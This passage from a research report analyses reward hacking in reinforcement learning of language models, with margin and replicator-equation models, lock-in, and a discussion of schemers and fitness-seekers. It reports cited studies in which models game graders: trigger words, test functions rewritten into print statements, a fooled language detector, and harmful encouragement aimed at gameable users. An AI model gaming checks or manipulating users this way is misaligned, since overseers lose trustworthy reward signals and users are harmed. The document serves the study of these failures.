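| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

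Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, as "Certainly" had. When the conditional advantage was negative, common phrases led to collapse, while rarer phrases faded and did little harm.

Egashira and colleagues say the rarer phrases faded because the oracle reward didn't reinforce them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flawed grader accepted every output with the phrase, so no such output ever scored below its group's average. A more likely cause is that training on correct outputs without the phrase, which earned the same reward and were more numerous, shifted the policy's general style away from it.

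The last two phrases in the table also differ in more than frequency. Repeating the prompt requires no arithmetic and is probably easier to learn than a working method that includes a check. With one run per phrase, we can't tell how much each difference mattered. A phrase that counts as rare here still appeared in about 13 of the 256 rollouts in every step, so we can learn little from this experiment about triggers that a policy hardly ever produces.

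The behaviour that goes with a trigger can vary between policies. The instruction-tuned Qwen model reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly" than the base models did. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already give many correct answers without the word, so the word had little connection with being right. When the grader rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language-detection software.

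### How soon and how fast an exploit spreads

Wang and colleagues studied the same connection in open-ended tasks, where a second judge added a bonus for one feature of the response. They distinguish a feature's *discoverability*, meaning how soon the policy begins to exploit it, from its *exploitability*, meaning how quickly the exploit spreads after that. (Exploitability in this sense is a speed, whereas the exploitable margin is an amount of reward.)

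Their explanation for discoverability is that a policy finds a feature sooner if good responses already tend to have it. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \neg T)\big)}$$

$B$ means a response has the feature, and $T$ means it does the task well, defined as a score above 0.5 from the unbiased judge. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses, and a value below 1 means it is more common in poor ones. Wang and colleagues tested four features on each of their two datasets, for eight settings in total.

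| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Rigid format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Friendly tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Friendly tone | VerInstruct | – | Never |
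| Rigid format | HealthBench | – | Never |

Exploitation generally began later when the odds ratio was lower. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with only six runs, it could be due to chance. The datasets also differ in ways other than the odds ratio. The words rewarded on VerInstruct had the highest ratio, yet exploitation began later there than in two of the HealthBench runs.

An odds ratio doesn't show how often a feature appears. It is 1 for a feature that appears in 40% of both good and poor responses, and also for one that appears in 0.1% of each. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the last two rows were too rare for the policy to find in the time available. A policy may not try a trigger unprompted even if it can produce it on request. The untrained Qwen3-4B used the friendly tone 98.67% of the time when they explicitly asked it to, yet on VerInstruct it never learned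 to exploit the reward for that tone.

Once exploitation began, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the rigid format, which the untrained model had produced least reliably when asked. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that difficulty limits how fast an exploit spreads, but the evidence comes from only one difficult feature. An investigator can run the same check on any trigger that is easy to describe by asking the policy to produce it and counting how often it succeeds.

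Egashira and colleagues found another kind of trigger that is hard to produce reliably. Their grader accepted any wrong answer whose length fell within a certain range. Every policy produces some outputs of the right length, so the errors occurred from the start. In most of these runs, however, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3, and learning was slower but did not level off. A policy can be sure of its reward if it only has to begin with "Certainly", but the length of an answer depends on everything the policy writes.

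Some length ranges were easier to hit than others. With wider ranges, the false-positive rate sometimes rose to around 0.5 and performance began to level off. Ranges around a length of 300 caused more problems than others, probably because outputs settle at about that length even under an exact grader, so the policy could get the undeserved reward without changing its output length.

### Persistent errors that the policy did not learn to exploit

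Test suites that grade code often have a different flaw. A weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, but that program usually passes only one task's weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how such errors affect a policy and preregistered the main analyses, committing to them before seeing the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, five times with each of two graders. One grader used MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other replaced these with about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang used the additional tests to score both sets of policies on 292 tasks that neither set had trained on.

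The policy did produce false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task from a base model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. The results predicted fairly well on which tasks false positives would be rewarded during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

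The errors also raised training reward. Policies trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than those trained with the additional tests. But on the held-out tasks they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The preregistered question was whether the loss could be as large as 1.5 points, and the interval rules that out.

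False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang therefore interprets the result as *selection* of mistakes the policy was already making. In this interpretation, the tests failed to correct the policy, but training didn't teach it to exploit them.

Two further observations support this reading, though Zhang labels this part of the analysis exploratory. First, untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the untrained models' accepted but faulty programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those of the trained policies. Second, on the task with the largest such error, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not settled on a single faulty program that the grader accepted.

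It isn't obvious why the errors didn't spread, since some updates favoured them. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so wrong code received all of the positive advantage. In groups where right and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so the update favoured neither.

The explanation suggested earlier for wrong answer keys probably applies here too. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted made up only a few percent of the policy's outputs at the start, but some came to dominate because the same pattern could earn a reward on any question. Zhang's false positives were more common in total, but each wrong program earned a reward on only one task, so the policy had no single behaviour to learn from them.

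The study has several limits. A constant share of false positives still means a growing number of them, because the total number of accepted programs was rising. Both sets of policies also improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't exclude, would be more than a third of the gain. The additional tests are also sometimes wrong. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives, only 47.57% were actually wrong code, so part of the extra 8.37 points was probably deserved.

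Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. The share of false positives stayed flat in one and fell in the other. Zhang also did new 800-step runs with both models, again with a preregistered test for growth, and found none. For deepseek-coder-1.3b, the test could detect an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama-3.2-1B, the test was much weaker and would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. The longer runs reused the same 250 training tasks. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, and a more capable policy might find a behaviour that works across many weak test suites.

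### What makes an error easier to learn

A few examples of an exploit in the training data can be enough to raise the behaviour above the sampling floor. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which found that if about 1% of fine-tuning examples contain an exploit, the behaviour resurfaces in later reinforcement learning.

Lyu and colleagues' own runs support the same conclusion. When a pattern made up 1% of the fine-tuning examples, it appeared in 0.4% to 0.7% of the policy's outputs, far more often than all 14 patterns combined had before fine-tuning. In three of four runs, patterns included in 1% of the examples eventually replaced a competing pattern included in 2%, because the judge accepted them more often.

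Exploitation was more common when a planted pattern made up more of the examples. With the main judges, it occurred in 0 of 112 cases when the pattern made up 0.3% of the examples, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4.0%, a trend just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). With the judge that was easiest to fool, all three runs with planted patterns showed exploitation, while none of the three matching control runs did. Developers often fine-tune on outputs from other models, so they may plant such examples without knowing it.

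An error is also easier to learn if the policy can tell which grader it faces. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one scenario, users describe a personal problem such as addiction or anger. Most of these users reward sound advice, but some, called *gameable*, reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Notes at the start of each conversation contain clues to which kind of user it is.

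Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The notes let it learn a different response for each kind of user. If it hadn't been able to tell them apart, training would have discouraged the harmful encouragement, because most users would have disliked it. An audit that averaged over all users would show that very few of them reward harmful encouragement, but not how often the gameable ones do.

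In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, the policy could also identify them from less obvious clues: arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or information that emerged only in the user's second message, though this was sometimes a little harder. Language models played all the users, so the results show what a policy can learn from such feedback but not how common gameable users are.

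These experiments also illustrate how training can produce behaviour that a policy rarely or never shows at the start. The initial model had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, but when all users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became steadily more extreme. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method is good at picking up slight changes in harmless responses that raise the reward. Because users can reward a response for being slightly more encouraging, the policy can reach extreme responses step by step, without first producing one by chance.

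Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share but not those of one particular person.

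## Comparing what errors pay with what honest improvement pays

Even when a policy can find and repeat an exploit, the exploit's advantage depends on how much reward the policy would get from doing the task honestly. Honest attempts get little reward while the policy is bad at the task and much more once it is good, so a grader error can offer a large advantage at the start of a training run and none at the end.

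### From rewards to growth

Suppose a policy has several ways of responding. Let $x_i$ be the share of outputs that respond in way $i$, $R_i$ their average grader reward, and $\bar R$ the average over all outputs. If each share grows in proportion to its size and to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

where the dot means the rate of change and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. Biologists use this *replicator equation* to model natural selection, and Rad and colleagues describe GRPO as a modified version of it.

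Now compare an exploit $b$ with an honest attempt $h$. The logarithm of each share changes at the rate $R_i - \bar R$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_b}{x_h} = (R_b-\bar R)-(R_h-\bar R) = R_b-R_h = M$$

The logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, or *log odds*, therefore changes at a rate equal to the exploitable margin. The average reward cancels, so other behaviours don't affect the ratio. If the margin stays at 0.6, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.8 per unit of time.

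$R_h$ is an average over all honest attempts, including those that fail. If an exploit always earns 1 and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the margin is 0.8, even though the grader gives the exploit and a right answer the same reward.

The derivation assumes that updates are small and are computed from exact averages rather than a few samples. It also assumes that each behaviour earns the same average reward on every question, and that strengthening one behaviour affects the others only because the shares must add up to one.

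### A race against improving honest work

In an invented example, an exploit earns 0.8 on average. Honest attempts earn 0.2 at first, and their reward climbs by 0.01 per unit of time until it reaches 0.9 at time 70. Up to then, the log odds rise by

$$\int_0^t (0.6-0.01s)\,ds = 0.6t-0.005t^2$$

An exploit that starts with a 1% share has log odds of −4.6 and overtakes honest attempts after about 8 units of time. An exploit that starts with a share of one in a billion has log odds of −20.7. The log odds rise by at most 18, reached at time 60, so this second exploit peaks at a share of about 6% and then declines.

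| Time | Honest reward | Margin | Exploit's share, from 1% | Exploit's share, from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 1% | 0.0000001% |
| 8 | 0.28 | +0.52 | 47% | 0.000009% |
| 20 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 99.5% | 0.002% |
| 40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | over 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0 | over 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | over 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.10 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

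The margin is the same in both cases at every moment, so whether the exploit takes over must also depend on how common it is at the start. Honest attempts receive more reward from time 60 onward, but an exploit that started at 1% is so common by then that it would keep its majority until about time 199.

### Lock-in

The table lets honest attempts improve at the same pace whether the policy makes many of them or almost none. But a policy that has stopped practising the task stops improving at it. Suppose instead that the honest reward rises at 0.01 times the share of outputs that attempt the task. With only these two behaviours, the margin falls at the rate $0.01(1-x_b)$ while $\ln x_b$ rises at the rate $(1-x_b)M$. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives

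$$\tfrac{1}{2}M^2 + 0.01\ln x_b = \text{constant}$$

For an exploit that starts at 1%, the honest reward now stalls at about 0.28 and the margin never falls below 0.52. The result is *lock-in*, where the policy never becomes good enough for honest work to earn more reward than the exploit, although it would have with practice. An exploit that starts at one in a billion still fades after peaking at 6.6%. In this example the margin reaches zero only after the exploit's share has multiplied by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, so any exploit that starts above roughly 15 in a billion locks in.

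Real training can't follow the equation down to shares that small, because the policy would almost certainly never sample such an exploit.

If the early growth of an exploit decides the outcome, chance should matter a great deal. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on mathematics against a pass/fail judge collapsed in 5 of 10 random seeds. Most of the collapsed policies settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. The margin calculated before training would have been the same for all ten seeds.

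### How policy gradients differ from the equation

Ordinary policy-gradient training changes the shares of rare behaviours more slowly than the replicator equation does. If the policy has one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each behaviour, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares, the gradient of expected reward changes each logit at the rate $x_i(R_i-\bar R)$. The extra factor $x_i$ appears because the policy seldom reinforces a behaviour it seldom samples. With only an exploit and honest attempts, the log odds then change at the rate $2x_bx_hM$. This has the same sign as the rate under the replicator equation, but when the exploit has a 1% share, the change is about fifty times slower.

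This makes a large difference to the example. If the honest reward climbs on the original schedule, an exploit that starts at 1% now peaks at about 1.5% and fades. It would have to start at about 3.3% to overtake honest attempts. (These figures depend on the invented pace of honest improvement.)

Rad and colleagues show that the policy again follows the plain replicator equation if each small step maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the policy just before that step. The more familiar penalty measures distance from the starting model.

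It isn't clear which version describes large models better. Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which exploitation began was inversely proportional to exposure. This is roughly what a policy gradient would produce for a rare behaviour, whereas under the replicator equation the delay depends on the logarithm of the behaviour's starting share. But they found this relationship in 12 runs with one small model.

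With more than two behaviours, the extra factor can reverse the direction of change. Suppose a policy has one logit each for right answers, wrong answers and a rare exploit that always earns 1. The exploit's margin over honest attempts is positive as long as some attempts fail, but its share of outputs grows only while right answers make up less than half of them. Above half, training raises the logit for right answers so much faster than the exploit's that the exploit's share shrinks along with that of wrong answers.

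GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves on each question but not the direction. According to Rad and colleagues, clipping also leaves the average direction unchanged when steps are small. Sampling a limited number of rollouts adds random fluctuations, which they compare to genetic drift in a small population. The fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

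### A trigger that pays only part of the time

In an experiment resembling the invented race, Egashira and colleagues repeated their "python" runs with a grader that accepted wrong answers containing that word only 80% or 50% of the time. They had set the difficulty so that training with an exact grader raised the reward from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

The outputs with "python" were nearly always wrong, so the exploit earned a reward of about 1, 0.8 or 0.5. Subtracting the honest reward gives the margins in the table.

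| Chance that the trigger pays | Margin when honest reward is 0.2 | Margin when honest reward is 0.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.8 | +0.1 | Collapse |
| 80% | +0.6 | −0.1 | Long delay without full collapse |
| 50% | +0.3 | −0.4 | No exploitation, slight delay |

At 80%, the Qwen model at first headed toward collapse. Its true performance began to recover after about step 100 but ended the run below the level reached with exact grading.

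The order of these outcomes fits the growth equation. The trigger that always earned a reward kept a positive margin even over a nearly perfect policy, while the other two would eventually have earned less reward than honest work. This comparison is this report's interpretation. Egashira and colleagues don't make it, and they did not vary the pace of honest improvement to test it.

The fit is also incomplete, because the margin for the 50% trigger was positive at first and the replicator equation therefore predicts at least a temporary rise. Perhaps honest attempts improved too quickly for the rise to matter, or the trigger was so rare that it grew very slowly.

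Qwen may also have recovered by slowly relearning arithmetic while continuing to write "python". When the grader rewards wrong answers containing the word 80% of the time, they receive 0.8 on average, while right answers receive 1. The grader therefore still has a Youden's J of 0.2 among outputs with the word, which could be enough for the policy to relearn arithmetic. When the grader always rewards the word, J among those outputs is zero. The false-positive rate during the recovery would help distinguish the explanations, since it should fall if the policy drops the word and stay near 80% if the policy keeps it.

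Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from the verdicts of an error-free grader, so it doesn't depend on how often the flawed grader rewards the trigger. Rewarding the trigger less often reduces the margin.

Egashira and colleagues got similar results in a related experiment, where they kept the trigger at 100% but replaced the flawed grader with an exact one at regular intervals. With an exact grader every tenth step, the exploit earned an average reward of about 0.9, and the policy still collapsed, though slightly more slowly. With an exact grader every other step, the exploit earned about 0.5, and the policy did not collapse.

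### Hack bias and leakage

The growth equation treats behaviours as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes right answers more likely can also make exploits more likely. Moya and colleagues analysed this for a pass/fail grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They assumed exact gradients and very small steps.

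Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. For the right answers $G$, the hacks $H$ and the rejected outputs $N$, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of each group fastest. The log odds of hacks against right answers then change at the rate

$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)^\top(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

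The first term in the brackets is *leakage from correctness to hacking*. It is positive when the direction that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers, and negative when that direction favours right answers over hacks. The second term is *hack bias*. It is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows with the share of hacks because more common hacks contribute more to the update.

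To test the equation, Moya and colleagues simulated a policy that chose among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. At the start, the grader accepted two-thirds of its choices, and 30% of those were hacks, which made the hack bias 1.2. They then changed only the features of the rejected responses, which altered the leakage.

With a leakage of +1, the share of right answers rose briefly and then fell. With −1, it rose for longer before falling, since the hack bias still outweighed the leakage. With −3, it kept rising throughout the plotted range. Hacks and right answers each earned a reward of 1 in all three conditions.

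In the simulation with positive leakage, the rejected responses resembled the right answers more than the hacks, so moving the policy away from them moved it toward the hacks. Something similar happens when honest attempts often fail, because the failures look much like the successes. The exploitable margin already accounts for this because it averages over all honest attempts.

Moya and colleagues also trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but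 only 2.2% were right.

A right answer and a copied hint earned the same reward, but copying is probably much more reliable than applying the rules to every digit. If so, the exploit spread with a positive margin over attempting the task, because copying earned the reward more often. Measuring how often each strategy passed at the start would settle this.

However, one of their mathematical examples has no such explanation. It gives a right answer, a hack and a rejected answer one logit each. The log odds of the hack against the right answer then change at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the shares of the hack and the right answer. If the hack starts at 30% and the right answer at 20%, the hack's lead grows even though both receive a reward of 1. This happens because the same extra factor that slows down rare behaviours gives the more common response more reinforcement.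 Moya and colleagues caution that not every neural policy will behave this way.

Rad and colleagues find the same effect among different ways of being right. In their model, the one most common at the start eventually replaces the others. So the effect isn't specific to exploits, and it would strengthen right answers if they were more common at the start.

### Exploitation returns when honest reward is scarce

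A policy may give up an exploit that fails and return to it later in a form that works. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed all the tests earned 3 more. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. The researchers allowed this to make exploitation easy to identify, and don't claim that production systems usually allow it.

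In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many outputs, but the new tests contained checks that their own code failed. The models then mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern in all five random seeds.

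The early rewrites had little or no margin over an honest attempt. The later ones received a reward of 3.5 whenever the code compiled. If honest code also compiles, and passes a fraction $s$ of the time, it receives $0.5+3s$ on average, so the margin is $3(1-s)$, or 2.55 at a 15% success rate.

Wu and Tang argue that models return to exploitation because honest reward is scarce. To test this, they switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, did go back. They also limited how many correct rollouts out of 256 could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to exploitation sooner when the limit was lower.

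Phi-4-mini's result on the easier problems is evidence that a positive margin isn't enough for a model to learn an exploit. Unless the model solved every problem, a rewrite with print statements would still have received more reward on average than an honest attempt. But the margin shrinks as the model solves more problems honestly, and under a policy gradient, reinforcing frequent right answers can make a rare exploit less likely even when the exploit receives more reward. The exploit might also have appeared in a longer run.

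Limiting correct rollouts didn't change the reward for any output. It removed some of the updates that strengthened honest work and reduced the policy's useful practice, so the honest reward probably rose more slowly. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a race, in which the speed of honest improvement matters as well as the margin at any moment.

By the end of training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its answers to new problems and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed the ability to rewrite tests, the models solved 1.2% and 1.9% of these problems, respectively. Models trained without that ability from the start solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Lock-in would produce this gap, but some of it may come from a habit of writing careless code that the models could still drop. The relative gap was much smaller on HumanEval, a separate set of programming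 problems, where Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% after training with the ability to rewrite tests and 68.2% after training without it.

### Does only the margin create pressure?

The claim can be tested only if an investigator chooses the behaviours to compare and measures their rewards before seeing which one becomes more common. Otherwise, the investigator could make it true by definition after any run, by labelling whichever behaviour spread as the exploit, finding some comparison in which it earned more reward, and calling the difference its margin.

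The margin counts penalties avoided as well as rewards gained, so it also covers the grader that rejected every answer in English. That grader gave no undeserved reward to answers in Chinese, but Qwen still gained by switching to Chinese because its correct answers were no longer rejected. If a model is right equally often in both languages, the margin for writing in Chinese equals the model's accuracy. OLMo gained the same kind of advantage by fooling the language detector, and the calculation treats the two cases the same way.

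A later test by Egashira and colleagues shows that one error can change the margin of another, which measuring each error separately would miss. They combined two errors, rejecting English and rewarding "Certainly", and gave priority to the rejection when an answer met both conditions. Qwen again switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and it only learned more slowly. OLMo collapsed completely, although "Certainly" alone had only caused a plateau. This is probably because OLMo could fool the language detector and write "Certainly" in the same answer, which then earned full reward whether or not the arithmetic was right.

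The same problem arises when an exploit and honest work can appear together. In most of the runs with an occasional exact grader, the policies kept the trigger but also learned to do the arithmetic correctly. An output with both the trigger and a correct answer earned full reward from both graders. In such cases an investigator has to compare the exploit alone, honest work alone and the two together, because comparing only the first two leaves out the combination that earns the most reward.

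Other errors do harm without pushing the policy toward an exploit. Random noise weakens or destabilises learning but doesn't reward one kind of wrong answer more than another. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject can at best reach a plateau, because the model gets no useful signal there. Once a policy earns full reward on every output, as it nearly did with the graders that accepted near misses, the exploit no longer earns more than other outputs. These cases are consistent with the claim, which is only about pressure toward exploits.

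The slight decline of the near-miss plateau under Dr. GRPO is harder to classify. As the decline began, Egashira and colleagues noticed that the model was producing more answers that were close but wrong, which earned the same reward as exact answers. A small reward advantage may have remained, for instance if the policy's less careful calculations landed within the tolerance more often than its careful ones, but near misses could also have spread without one.

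The equal-reward example of Moya and colleagues is a clearer exception. A hack that starts out more common than the right answer can extend its lead even when both earn the same reward, as long as the policy still produces some rejected outputs. Leakage can have the same effect if right answers happen to resemble rejected answers more than hacks do. Suppose rejected answers tend to be short, right answers are longer, and hacks are longer still. Training that moves the policy away from short answers could then favour hacks over right answers, even if an honest attempt succeeds as often as a hack. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributes in large language models.

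"Only" is therefore too strong, because shared parameters and a head start can spread an exploit that has no margin, and a policy can still settle on honest work when an exploit has a positive margin. The margin does explain most of the cases in which an exploit takes over, provided that it includes failed attempts, avoided penalties and combinations, and that investigators track it as the policy improves.

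## When exploiting particular errors becomes aiming at the grader

A policy may exploit an error with a large margin for a long time without acquiring a general tendency to target the grader.

### A habit, a collection of exploits, and reasoning about the grader

Three different policies could earn the same reward in training. One has a habit that happens to trigger a grader error. Another has several exploits, each tied to one kind of task, such as saying "Certainly" in arithmetic and rewriting tests in programming. The third works out what its current grader is likely to reward and does that, whether it is an exploit or honest work.

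A new grader error can show whether a policy reasons about the grader or has only learned a habit or a collection of exploits. Suppose the policy happens to read that graders now favour answers with a numbered list. If it reasons about the grader, it may start adding numbered lists straight away. Otherwise, it won't change its answers until further training rewards the lists, because it hasn't learned that exploit.

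Behaviour that adapts to the grader is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the grader. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that behaved differently with users whose feedback it could game, but it could have learned a separate response to each clue about the user without learning a general method for working out what raters want.

A positive margin on one error favours the exploit over honest work, but it doesn't favour reasoning about the grader over a habit that produces the same exploit. Suppose one rollout contains "Certainly" because the policy tends to be polite, and another contains it because the policy reasoned that the grader rewards the word. Both earn a reward of 1, so the margin between them is zero. The update from the first rollout strengthens politeness, and that habit is probably far more common than the reasoning at the start of training.

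### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motives an AI will have after training. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restates it. The model concerns *cognitive patterns*, which are pieces of internal computation that influence what an AI does. It uses the consequences of the actions a pattern causes in training to predict how much influence that pattern will keep once the AI is deployed. In reinforcement learning, actions help a pattern keep its influence mainly by earning reward.

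Three families of motive do best by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something close to it, such as being deployed. *Schemers* want something else in the long run and pursue reward because it helps them get it. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives, such as hard-coding test answers and flattering users, that earn as much reward as the other two. A policy with a collection of exploits is a kludge, and one that reasons about the grader could be a fitness-seeker or a schemer.

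All three behave almost identically in training, so reward can't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research therefore considers other influences, which it calls implicit priors. A single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage over a kludge because more situations reinforce it. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, from its long-term goal to the reward, and that step might weaken if training never uses it. These are reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously, but Redwood Research considers it far from certain that they will arise.

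According to a later clarification of the model, the motive matters even when the behaviour is the same. A kludge of drives tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently, whereas a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward as they become available. The model also has a large omission, according to the clarification, because it ignores what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and this reflection may matter more than selection.

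If different motives earn the same reward, their starting frequencies may decide which one dominates. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this with a simulated policy that chooses among three cognitive patterns. One usually fails the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned one still succeeds in new situations. Whichever of these two was more common at the start came to dominate, for the same reason that a hack can outgrow an equally rewarded right answer if it starts out more common. The success curves during training looked the same whichever pattern was winning.

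A grader error breaks the tie between motives if it gives one of them more reward. In another simulation by Geodesic, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and a hack always works. With exact gradients, the hack eventually takes over, although a policy that starts out rarely hacking learns to work honestly before it switches. With few sampled rollouts, luck in the first few steps can decide which behaviour dominates by the end of a run. These simulations treat each behaviour or motive as a single adjustable number, and Geodesic presents them as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

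### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training policies for high reward does not imply that they will have reward as their goal. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

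The argument starts from the premise that rewards work by changing the network. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, which were probably about recognising and carrying trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has given it no desire to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button could make it stop caring about putting trash away.

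The essay also objects that inferring a goal from selection would justify false or unsupported conclusions. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat that as their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze always marks the goal, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

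Turner originally argued in the essay that an untrained agent would have no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. The main reply is that language models have read a great deal about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward can occur in early rollouts and training can strengthen them. Turner accepted this in a 2025 note to the essay, adding that the question then has to be settled by experiment.

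The essay raises another possible reply, which is that training is varied. A method for solving mazes earns reward only in mazes, but reasoning about reward could earn it in mazes, sonnets and everything else. Grader errors could strengthen this advantage. When graders are accurate, doing the task always earns reward, so a policy that aims only at the task loses nothing. Exploitable errors let a policy earn reward without doing the task. If there is only one such error, a simple habit still matches reward perfectly, but with fifty unrelated errors it is harder to find anything simple that the rewarded outputs share, except that the grader accepts them.

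Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A policy that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the grader, but it isn't necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it may not be pursuing the reward signal itself. Targeting the grader is a broader category, which includes policies that try to satisfy whatever grader they face but would never overwrite their own score. Turner could therefore be right about reward optimizers even if training often produces policies that target the grader.

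### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, turns the point about variety into a mathematical model. It sorts rollouts into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. On a given *environment*, meaning a training task with its own grader, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts with reward-seeking reasoning. The *reward-seeking skill* $s_R$ is the average reward of those rollouts, and the *local skill* $s_L$ is the average reward of the rest. Local skill covers whatever the policy has learned about that environment without thinking about reward, including honest competence and exploitative habits. The difference $s_R - s_L$ is the *skill gap*.

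Training can change all three quantities. If each has its own log odds and training follows the gradient of $R$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} &= \alpha_p\,p(1-p)(s_R-s_L)\\
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s_R}{1-s_R} &= \alpha_R\,p\,s_R(1-s_R)\\
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s_L}{1-s_L} &= \alpha_L\,(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line resembles the growth equation for exploits, with the skill gap in place of the exploitable margin. The constants $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_L$ are *learnabilities*, which determine how fast each skill improves with practice. The term is narrower here than when it describes a grader error. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so a rare way of thinking improves slowly.

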